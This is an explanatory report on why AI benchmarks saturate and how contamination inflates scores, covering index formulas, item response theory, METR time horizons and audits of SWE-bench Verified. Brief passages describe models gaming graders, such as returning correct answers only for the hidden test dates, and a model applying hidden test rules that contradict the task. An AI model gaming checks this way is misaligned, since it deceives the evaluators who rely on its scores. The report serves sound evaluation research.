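A benchmark with sound tasks and a fair harness can still fail to separate models if all of them are too good for it or all are too weak. Suppose five models take the invented benchmark of 300 software repairs, and each passes between 291 and 294. They can evidently do repairs of this kind, but a difference of three tasks is too small to show which model is best, and the scores don't show whether any of the five could do a harder repair.

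### Saturation and stagnation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are near the maximum and too close to tell apart statistically. If the top scores are that close but well below the maximum, the benchmark has stagnated. Stagnation may mean that current models share a limitation, or that the test is too noisy or insensitive to detect differences between them. Stagnation can also end. In slides on the paper, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) say that scores on the first ARC-AGI, an older puzzle test from the makers of ARC-AGI-3, stopped clustering after a breakthrough in how models work.

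The highest score a model can reach on a benchmark, its ceiling, is often below 100%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 2020. A model that answers correctly therefore can't score much above 93%, and frontier models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted a growth curve to the record MMLU scores and got a similar ceiling of 94%. The agreement is reassuring, but the curve was fitted to only seven data points, and the same method gave HumanEval, a coding test, a ceiling of 104%, which is impossible. Counting bad questions is a safer way to estimate the ceiling, as the errors in FrontierMath showed.

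A benchmark's usefulness also depends on which models are being compared. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) distinguishes ceiling saturation, where the best two or three models score around 95% or more, from discriminative saturation, where most models score above 90%. A benchmark with only ceiling saturation can still rank the models below the top few.

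They also compare three models on two tests. On MATH 500, a set of competition problems, GPT-4.1 scored 87.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91% and DeepSeek 3.1 91.5%. On one of their own tasks, which asks for logical proofs that a program can check, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, Gemini 94% and DeepSeek 49%. Writing formal proofs is a different skill from finding numerical answers, so the second set of scores doesn't show that the first is wrong. But Gemini and DeepSeek were half a point apart on the first test and 45 points apart on the second, so a half-point gap where scores bunch near the top clearly doesn't show how two models will compare on a related test.

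### An index of saturation

To measure how tightly the top scores are bunched, Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the statistical noise in that gap:

noise = √[ s₁(1 − s₁) / m + s₅(1 − s₅) / m ]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / noise

saturation index = e^(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, and m is the effective number of tasks. The index is close to 1 when the gap between the scores is small compared with the noise, and close to 0 when the gap is large. By default, Akhtar and colleagues set m to the square root of the actual number of tasks. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen tasks to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want the largest ones to look unsaturated merely because of their size.

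Suppose the top score is 92%, the fifth is 90%, and the benchmark has 400 tasks. The default treats these as 20 tasks, so the noise is about 9 points, R is 0.22 and the index is 0.95, which is rated "very high". If all 400 tasks are counted, the same scores give noise of about 2 points, an R of 0.99 and an index of 0.38, which is rated "moderate".

The paper gives the figures for five real benchmarks. Applying the formula with every task counted produces the last column:

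| Benchmark | Tasks | Gap from first to fifth | Index (default) | Index (all tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | under 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | under 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | under 0.001 |

The two versions of the index rank the study's 60 benchmarks in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stay in the same one of five categories. The index is therefore useful for comparing how crowded benchmarks are at the top, but much less useful for determining whether a particular benchmark is saturated.

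Even when it counts every task, the index is not a proper test of whether models differ. If five equally good models made independent errors on 400 tasks, luck alone would typically spread their scores over about 3.3 points, so the 2-point gap in the example is no evidence of a difference. With all tasks counted, the index for five equal models would typically be about 0.08, which wrongly suggests that the benchmark separates them well. In practice, luck would spread the scores somewhat less, because all the models answer the same tasks. The default errs the other way on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. It treats them as 50 questions, so an 11.4-point gap falls short of the paper's own threshold for a statistically significant difference. Comparing two models' answers task by task is a better way to find out whether they differ.

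The index also leaves out half of the definition of saturation. It takes the highest score so far as the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench therefore gets an index of 0.99, even though its top scores are around 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this case as stagnation, but a benchmark that models have nearly solved can get the same index.

### How common saturation is

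Of the 60 text-based benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high or very high saturation. These categories depend heavily on the choice of m, so the exact count matters less than the general finding that the top models' scores are tightly bunched on many well-known tests.

A benchmark's age and its number of tasks were the most consistent predictors of the index. Of the benchmarks up to two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, although this trend is not statistically significant on its own. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually optimise their models for a fixed test. But the older tests were also written for weaker models, so today's models would score near the maximum even if nobody had optimised for those tests. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't identify the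 cause.

The effect of size is partly built into the formula. Scores of 92% and 90% give an index of 0.95 on 400 tasks but 0.61 on 40,000, because the noise shrinks as the benchmark grows. This is appropriate because larger tests measure more finely, but it makes the correlation less surprising.

Akhtar and Reuel list the idea that keeping test questions private prevents saturation among the myths that the study refutes. The study didn't detect a benefit from privacy, but it compared 56 public benchmarks with only four private ones, so it had almost no chance of detecting one. About half of all the benchmarks were saturated. If private benchmarks saturate at the same rate, there is a 1 in 16 chance that none of the four would be saturated. Even that result, the best possible one for privacy, would not have reached the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

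### What a saturated benchmark can still show

On Math-500, the top five models in the study scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, or 491 to 496 problems out of 500. If the problems are sound and the models hadn't memorised the answers, these scores are excellent evidence that all five can solve competition problems of this level. The benchmark has done its job, and Akhtar and colleagues say that saturation of this kind is a sign of progress. (They also note contamination in Math-500, so the condition about memorised answers is a real one.)

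The same scores are poor evidence about which model is best. If one model solves 98% of such problems in the long run and another 99%, testing each on 500 problems gives only about a 25% chance of detecting the difference. This chance is called statistical power, and reaching the usual target of 80% takes about 2,300 problems per model. The difference may still matter, since the first model makes twice as many mistakes, and someone who gives it thousands of problems will notice.

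Testing two models on more problems of the same kind would eventually show which makes fewer mistakes on them, but not how much harder a problem either could solve. A model that can only just do competition mathematics and one that can also do original research might both score 99%.

Saturation is most misleading when the test is poor. Models that score near 100% on it may have mastered only the test. Akhtar and Reuel call this the worst case, because it creates "false confidence that a capability question is resolved". Forty of the 60 benchmarks they studied had documented quality problems, though these ranged from wrong answers to an unbalanced mix of languages.

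### How much one task can tell

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, explains why tasks stop being informative. It places models and tasks on a single scale. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model passes a task is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model passes half the time. The discrimination, a, determines how steeply the probability of passing rises with ability around that point. When a is high, models slightly below the required ability mostly fail and models slightly above it mostly pass. The probability barely changes with ability when a is low, and even some very able models fail.

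To estimate ability from results, we want tasks on which a small change in ability makes a noticeable difference to the outcome. The slope of the curve, aP(1 − P), measures that difference. A single result also has random variation, with a variance of P(1 − P). Dividing the square of the slope by the variance gives the task's information about the model:

information = a²P(1 − P)

P(1 − P) is largest when P is 50% and shrinks towards zero at both ends. If a model is almost certain to pass, its pass is no surprise and hardly changes our estimate. A failure would be more revealing, but it almost never happens. With a = 1.5, the formula gives:

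| Distance between ability and difficulty | Pass rate if too easy | Pass rate if too hard | Information | Tasks needed to equal one matched task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.56 | 1 |
| 1 | 82% | 18% | 0.34 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 95% | 5% | 0.10 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 98.9% | 1.1% | 0.024 | 23 |
| 4 | 99.75% | 0.25% | 0.006 | about 100 |

Information from separate tasks adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A hundred tasks matched to a model's ability give a standard error of about 0.13 units. A hundred tasks that are four units too easy or too hard give a standard error of about 1.3 units, no better than a few well-chosen tasks would give.

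A task that is much too easy or too hard for a model provides little information about its ability, even if the task has high discrimination. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) finds that discrimination matters most when difficulty is close to ability and has only a modest effect when it is far away. In the two-parameter model, higher discrimination can even reduce the information. Doubling discrimination (*a*) from 1.5 to 3 on a task four units below the model's ability reduces its information from about 0.006 to 0.00006, because the model is even more certain to pass.

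The simple version assumes that the weakest models always fail and the strongest always pass. In practice, a weak model can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question, and a strong model can be marked wrong because the answer key is wrong. Fuller versions of the theory therefore add a lower and an upper limit to the curve. Both limits further reduce the information at the ends of the scale.

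Researchers estimate difficulty and discrimination from the results of many models, so the estimates could change with a different set of models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) found that, for the models it analysed, college mathematics, abstract algebra and high-school mathematics had the lowest average discrimination of all MMLU subjects. When discrimination is near zero, the difficulty estimate is unreliable too, because a nearly flat curve could cross 50% almost anywhere.

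A simpler check is to correlate the models' results on one question with their totals on all the others. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) did this for MMLU and found one question with a correlation of 0.84. Two others had correlations near zero or negative, and some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on them. A correlation that low is a good reason to reread the question and its answer key. For MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, the estimates stayed fairly stable when the set of models changed.

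Estimates of item information are least trustworthy for the models that people most want to compare. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) calculated the information of benchmark items at five levels of ability and found that it was almost zero for a large share of them, especially for the weakest and strongest models. Allowing for uncertainty about each item's difficulty changed which items looked most informative. At the 75th percentile of ability, the rankings with and without this allowance had a correlation of −0.40, so using them to choose tasks for a strong model would produce quite different sets.

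### A middling score can hide bunching

Every model can score near 50% on a benchmark even when most of its tasks don't separate the models. FrontierMat, a recent materials science benchmark, comes close to this. In each of its 330 multiple-choice problems, a model reads about a real study and has to choose the results or conclusions that the study supports. *FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of five general-purpose models, GPT-6 Astra scored highest at 53.7% and GLM-5.3 lowest at 45.0%.

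Some of the five models solved 96 of the problems, or 29%, while others failed them. All five solved another 105, and none solved the remaining 129. These averages fall in the middle, with plenty of room at both ends, because they combine problems that are too easy for this group with problems that are too hard, or possibly faulty.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether each problem favours the stronger models. They added a sixth model, which they had trained on materials science, and correlated the models' scores on each problem with their scores on the rest. On 153 problems, all six models had the same score, so no correlation could be calculated. Of the other 177, 73% had a positive correlation, and the median was 0.36. So only about 130 of the 330 problems both separate the models and tend to favour the better ones.

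That is evidence that the benchmark measures something consistent, but it is weak evidence about any single problem. With six models, an unrelated problem would have a positive correlation about half the time, and correlations of 0.4 or more in either direction would be common. Chen and colleagues therefore have good grounds for saying that informative problems mostly correlate positively, but much weaker grounds for identifying the bad ones. They did not fit an item response model, which would need more than six AI models.

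The paper treats the 129 unsolved problems as room for future models to improve, which is right only if the problems are sound. On 81 of them, at least three models gave the same wrong answer, which could come from a shared misconception or a faulty answer key. Expert reviewers checked every problem, which makes widespread errors less likely, but the paper acknowledges that the original studies may contain mistakes.

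Even with so many uninformative problems, FrontierMat showed a difference that an older test did not. Chen and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on materials science and compared it with the original. On MaScQA, a set of questions from a graduate entrance exam, the trained model scored 94.9% and the original 94.8%. On FrontierMat, they scored 55.4% and 36.7%. Some of that gap might come from practice with a similar question format, but the trained model also gained 8.6 and 14.0 points on two other public materials benchmarks. The training evidently improved something that MaScQA was too easy to measure.

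### When a model outgrows METR's tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to avoid saturation by using tasks that vary widely in difficulty, from ones that take a person a few seconds to ones that take many hours. METR then estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Human time corresponds to difficulty in item response theory, and the time horizon corresponds to ability.

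This works as long as the suite contains tasks both below and above the model's level. Lee explains that a strong model's estimate becomes more uncertain, because there are too few failures on long tasks to set an upper limit, whereas on MMLU its score would get stuck at the maximum. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate of about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

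METR (2026) had enlarged the suite only that January, from 170 to 228 tasks, and raised the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This narrowed the intervals for the models of the time. In March, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports the result as "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long.

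Five tasks are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If a model passed three of them, its true rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Even if it passed all five, a true rate as low as 55% would produce that result one time in twenty. The other 223 tasks help by showing how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, but most of them are far too easy for a very strong model. The estimate is good evidence that Mythos Preview can often do tasks that take people a working day, but the suite couldn't distinguish a horizon of 16 hours from one of 50.

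The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but this is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to establish how long a task takes, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Few experienced programmers can also spare the month that such a task takes.

METR published a larger update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that what models can do is also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that the new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), also a second-hand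 report, cites *The Information* for the claim that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about one working week. If so, the new tasks let METR measure well beyond the 16 hours at which it had to stop in the spring. But the human times for the longest tasks are estimates, so the new measurements depend on how accurate those estimates are.

The update also includes a result at the bottom of the scale. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own staff judge them. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of the designs useful. The models failed the task as set, but a model whose designs were nearly useful would score zero, the same as one whose designs were worthless.

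### When almost nobody succeeds

The information formula is symmetric, so a task four units too hard is as uninformative as one four units too easy. Tasks with many steps are especially likely to produce scores near zero. If a model must complete ten steps in a row and has a 50% chance of succeeding at each, it will finish about one attempt in a thousand. If it improves greatly, to 80% per step, it will still fail 89% of the time. On a benchmark of twenty such tasks, the improved model would have about a one in ten chance of scoring zero.

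Trials of how much AI helps people can have the same difficulty. In a randomised trial published in 2026, Hong and colleagues compared laboratory novices who had access to AI models with novices who did not. The comparison matters for biosecurity because people worry that AI could enable amateurs to do dangerous laboratory work. Four of the 77 participants with AI help (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

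One more success in the AI group would have made the two groups practically equal, so the result is weak evidence that AI did harm. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. In relative terms, the novices with AI help could have been anywhere from about a fifth as likely to finish as the others to nearly three times as likely. The result counts against a very large benefit, but it doesn't show that AI made no difference. AI could still have doubled the novices' chance of finishing, which could be important if the procedure were dangerous.

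A power calculation shows that the trial could reliably detect only a large effect on this measure. In the unaided group, 6.6% finished. AI help would have had to raise that rate to about 22% for the trial to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. If AI had doubled the rate to 13%, the chance would have been only about one in four. Reliably detecting a doubling would take about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part.

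Scoring each step separately can recover some of the lost information. If unaided novices complete each of five independent steps 58% of the time, about 6.6% of them will complete all five. If AI help raises the rate for each step to 67%, the share who complete all five doubles. With groups as large as those in the trial, comparing results on all the individual steps would detect that improvement about 70% of the time, if everyone attempted every step. In practice, the chance of detecting it would be lower because real steps aren't independent, since a careful person tends to do well on all of them. It would usually still be higher than if we compared only how many people finished everything.

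A larger trial of the same kind would have given a more precise answer about the mid-2025 AI models that the participants used, but answering the question for the more capable models that followed requires a new trial.

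## Can a high score leave it open whether the model has the ability?

A model can pass the date-repair task without being able to fix the bug. If the library is public, the model may have read the corrected function in training and reproduce it from memory. It may also exploit the grader, for instance by finding out which dates the hidden tests use and returning the right answers for only those dates.

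Either way, models without the ability pass more often, so a pass is weaker evidence. Take the good test from earlier, with pass rates of 90% and 10%, and suppose that every model now has a 60% chance of remembering the answer. Capable models will pass 96% of the time and incapable ones 64%, so one pass raises the probability that a model is capable from 50% to only 60%, instead of 90%. A failure still lowers it to 10%, because only models that didn't remember the answer can fail. Weak elicitation has the opposite effect, making failures less informative.

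### How recalled answers change a score

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Suppose a model recalls the answers to a share m of the tasks and solves a share a of the rest. Then:

score = m + (1 − m)a

Three very different models can all score 80%:

| Share recalled (m) | Share of the rest solved (a) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 50% | 80% |
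| 75% | 20% | 80% |

The first model can do most tasks of this kind and the third can do few, but nobody could tell that from the score. Fresh tasks of equal difficulty would show the difference. With no answers to recall, the three models would score 80%, 50% and 20%. Running the same tasks again won't help, because each model will recall the same answers.

If a model's score on the old tasks is s and its score on the new ones is a, the share of old answers it recalled is m = (s − a) / (1 − a). A model that falls from 80% to 50% recalled 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%, of the old answers. The new tasks must be as difficult as the old ones, which is hard to achieve. If they are slightly harder and a model that recalled none of the old answers falls from 80% to 70%, the formula wrongly gives m as a third.

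Recall also raises the score by less than the share of tasks recalled, because the model might have solved some of those tasks anyway. If the second model could have solved half of the tasks it recalled, contamination added 30 points to its score, not 60.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three reviewers for each. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

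OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. At least 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable model or person.

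In 49 of these tasks, the tests require details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. In another 26, the tests check for functionality the description doesn't specify. One such task comes from a code change that fixed three issues, and the tests cover all three even though the description covers only one. The other seven have miscellaneous faults.

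The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If every model failed all of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and a model at 80.9% could gain at most 2.7 points.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't explicitly request. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

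OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns to see how far the problem extended. Given a snippet of one task description, GPT-5.2 described the original fix, including the method and the new condition. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method changed in another fix and quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task description and its fix, including the line numbers. So models from three companies had been trained on at least some of the solutions.

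The probe doesn't give a value for m, because OpenAI published examples but no count. GPT-5 also had the answers and could have revealed hints about them, although a second model checked the strongest cases for this.

The same benchmark can thus understate a model's ability because some tasks are faulty and overstate it because the model remembers answers. Suppose a hypothetical model passes 400 of the 500 tasks, including 31 of the 82 faulty ones, all 31 from memory. It passed 369 of the other 418 tasks, or 88%, so its score of 80% looks too low. But if it also remembered the answers to 300 of those 418, it worked out only 69 of the remaining 118, or 58%, and 80% is much too high.

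Looking only at the hard tasks doesn't solve this problem. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that hard tasks provide most of the trustworthy evidence because easy ones are more likely to have leaked into training data. But more than half of the hard SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI audited were faulty.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page about its own runs of the benchmark, now marks it as "Flawed". OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where its probe had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. It withdrew that recommendation after its July audit found many broken tasks there.

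### Searching for copied text

The most direct way to look for contamination is to search the training data for passages from the test. Developers usually search for n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a set of open-source models, reports a search for eight-token runs from 208 benchmarks. The search flagged at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the data. The developers removed the matches for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results, but acknowledge that their search can't find paraphrased or translated questions.

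Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much such searches miss. They looked in Olmo 3's public training data for semantic duplicates, which are training examples that would teach a model to solve a test problem even though they share little of its wording. The best standard filter would have removed 6.5% of the duplicates they found for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and all the filters combined would have removed 10.9%. For MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, the combined filters would have removed 0.6%.

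Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the CodeForces problems. The MBPP figure is easy to believe, since exercises such as flattening a nested list are common. The CodeForces figure is less certain. A language model judged at least 100 candidates for each problem, so wrongly accepting only 1.4% of them could produce a figure of 76% even if there were no real duplicates. To reduce this risk, they had a stronger model recheck the matches.

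Developers can also miss exact copies of test questions in their training data. The Olmo team filtered its data, but at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the team reported scores, was still in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data word for word. The team has since fixed the error.

Outsiders can't search the training data of most frontier models, but they can compare a model's output with the original solution. *E2E-SWE* (2026) does this for 186 tasks in which agents build a program from a specification. It measures how much of the agent's code consists of 12-token runs that also appear in the original program. For Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, the overlap was above 50% on 24 to 30 tasks each. For eight other models, it was below 50% on every task. Those eight were writing the same programs, so standard coding phrases probably don't explain the difference.

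*SWE Atlas* (2026) found little similarity between agents' passing solutions and the originals on its own coding tasks, but acknowledges that this doesn't rule out contamination. A model that remembers how a solution works but writes it differently would escape a similarity check. *SWE Atlas* also reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it screened several versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation and left the suspicious problems out of its headline scores.

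### Asking for details the model shouldn't know

OpenAI's probe is an example of a second method, which tests whether a model can supply parts of a task that were left out of the prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) applies a simple version to four base models, which haven't yet had the training that turns them into assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often went on to write other questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers. On the coding test HumanEval, it also reproduced the test's misspelling "examble".

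The researchers counted a task as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question and the reference answer. ERNIE did this for 96.3% of HumanEval, 85.4% of the science test OpenBookQA and 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did it for 9.1% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

They then recalculated the scores with no credit for leaked tasks. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. But this rule overcorrects, because a model that leaks 96% of a test can't score more than 4% on it, however capable it is. The published figures imply that ERNIE correctly answered about 97% of the OpenBookQA questions it didn't leak, and more than 86% of those in GSM8K. Either it can answer such questions, or it had seen these too and the strict matching rule missed them. ERNIE certainly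 leaked tasks, but these results don't show which explanation is right.

The evidence is weaker when a model could have guessed the detail. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) revealed SWE-bench Verified tasks to models piece by piece, and experts checked the models' replies for information they hadn't yet received. For each model, more than 65% of the tasks showed signs of a leak, but this includes cases where the model only named the right file or function. Models can evidently guess many file names, since *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study in which they named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% on tasks from elsewhere. Chen and colleagues also found that models recalled parts of the actual fix or tests for more than 18% of the tasks, which is more convincing evidence of a leak.

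Comparing a model with an older version can show how much of its apparent knowledge of hidden tests is guesswork. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats an experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker on Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which a language model reads an agent's reasoning and looks for rules that exist only in the hidden tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated such rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor Kimi K3 did so on one. When asked to list their instructions, K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks and K3 on 6. In one task, to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach, K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Music textbooks give conventional ranges, so that example alone is weak evidence, but K3 could presumably have used the same conventions. Schaeffer and Räuker also found that K3.1 kept applying a hidden rule after they changed the task to contradict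 it, which is hard to explain as a sensible guess.

A model that can't produce such details may still have benefited from seeing the test, so a negative result doesn't clear it.

### Comparing tasks from before and after training

If a model does worse on problems published after its training data ends, the older problems may have leaked into that data. Researchers have found such a decline on LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to reword 400 of these problems so that the same solutions still worked. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had declined on the original problems but showed no clear decline on the reworded ones.

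They also used a language model to write 1,643 difficult questions from mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months. Eight models did slightly better on questions from papers published after their training data ended, by 2.2 points on average. But on fill-in-the-blank questions made from the abstracts of such papers, most models did worse when the paper was published after that date. The scores of three older models fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points.

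A model whose score doesn't decline may therefore still have been exposed to the material. Exposure to the paper may not have helped it answer a reworded question. For someone who only wants to know whether a score is inflated, that would be almost as reassuring as no exposure. But a score can also hold steady or rise because the later questions are easier, which Zhang and colleagues suggest as a possible reason why some models improved. Harder questions can likewise lower a score without any contamination.

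### Rewriting the tasks

Rewriting a task keeps its difficulty roughly the same while making it less familiar. Chen and colleagues did this for SWE-bench Verified by rewording the problem, renaming the project's files and functions, reordering the code, and rewriting some of it to do the same thing differently. These are the results with all the changes together:

| Model | Original tasks | Rewritten tasks | Drop |
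|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 points |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 points |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the strongest signs of a leak) | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 points |

New names hurt performance the most, while rewording the problem made almost no difference. More than 80% of the extra actions that two of the models took were for navigating the code.

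One objection is that strange names make any project harder to understand. Chen and colleagues tested this by applying the same changes to 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and its score stayed at 17.3%. This supports their explanation only weakly, because the model solves just 19 of these tasks. If it lost the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would solve four or five fewer, a drop that chance could easily hide. Familiarity with Django is also a real advantage to a programmer who works on it. The drop on SWE-bench Verified shows that part of the score depends on familiarity with these projects, but not that the models memorised the answers.

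MaxxBench is also made by rewriting tasks, and its changes alter what the tasks require. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0% on 89 modified coding tasks, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of that drop may have occurred because the modified tasks are harder, and there is no similar check on tasks the models couldn't have seen to rule this out.

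Rewriting can also miss contamination completely. In *LeakScale*, a single-author preprint, Singh (2026) invented 2,048 small programming tasks, half of them database queries and half Python programs. Each task had four possible answers, and the right one depended on an arbitrary fact that a model could know only from training. For each kind of task, Singh trained two versions of each of two models, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, so that every task had one version of each model trained on its fact and one that wasn't. Training on the fact raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, from about 25%, the level expected by chance.

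When Singh paraphrased the tasks, the advantage hardly changed. In the largest case, it went from 10.7 to 10.3 points, so a contamination check that compared the original with the paraphrase would have detected less than half a point of it. Deeper changes to the tasks reduced the advantage to between 2.8 and 5.6 points but never removed it. These effect sizes don't carry over to real benchmarks, because Singh designed the tasks so that only the memorised fact could help. But the findings do make results such as the one in *MathConstruct* (2025) less reassuring, where most models scored about the same on rephrased mathematics problems as on the originals.

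### Is contamination sometimes harmless?

One defence of contaminated benchmarks is that models forget the questions they saw in training. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models with up to 1.6 billion parameters on data that included benchmark questions up to 144 times. They found that a model could forget even 144 repetitions if it trained on more than five times the data that a standard rule recommends for its size, as many modern models do. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found substantial forgetting, but the effect of 144 repetitions was still statistically significant. The paper suggests that unequal groups of questions may account for some of its results.

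ERNIE plainly hadn't forgotten HumanEval. Timing probably matters, because a model has less chance to forget questions that it sees near the end of training. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a small model trained on six entire benchmarks three times over, late in its development. It scored an average of 10.8 points higher than a version trained on a similar amount of clean data, but it still reached only 53%, while a version trained on 1.2 million clean examples reached 61%. A model can therefore see an answer in training and still fail to recall it, and the share of tasks that leaked can be much larger than m.

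Another defence is that contamination need not change which model comes first. If every model recalls the same share of the answers, the gaps shrink but the order stays the same. With m at 60%, models that solve 50% and 70% of the remaining tasks score 80% and 88%. But the four base models leaked between 6.7% and 96.3% of HumanEval, so it isn't safe to assume equal shares. Large gaps have survived better than small ones. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek stayed far ahead of the two GPT models, while the GPT models, which started only about two points apart, swapped places.

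A deeper defence is that training on test-like material can be real learning. Students who practise on old exam papers learn some mathematics as well as some answers. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this by training Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark, then testing it on the other half. On MuSR, whose questions about stories take several steps of reasoning, accuracy on the unseen half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, so the model had learned something it could apply to new questions. But its score didn't improve on a related benchmark, TrueDetective, which is a set of detective puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation.

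The evidence for the word "shallow" is weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the puzzles may have been too hard to reveal an improvement. ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, was paired with science questions, and training on the puzzles probably wouldn't raise scores on those much. The best-matched pair was MBPP and HumanEval, which both ask for short Python programs. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the HumanEval score from 55% to 67%, which looks like real learning. Training on exact copies of MBPP didn't raise the HumanEval score.

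A model that has practised on thousands of MuSR-like stories and can now solve new ones has the ability to solve that kind of story. Its score is misleading when someone presents it as evidence of general reasoning.

### When the model exploits the grader

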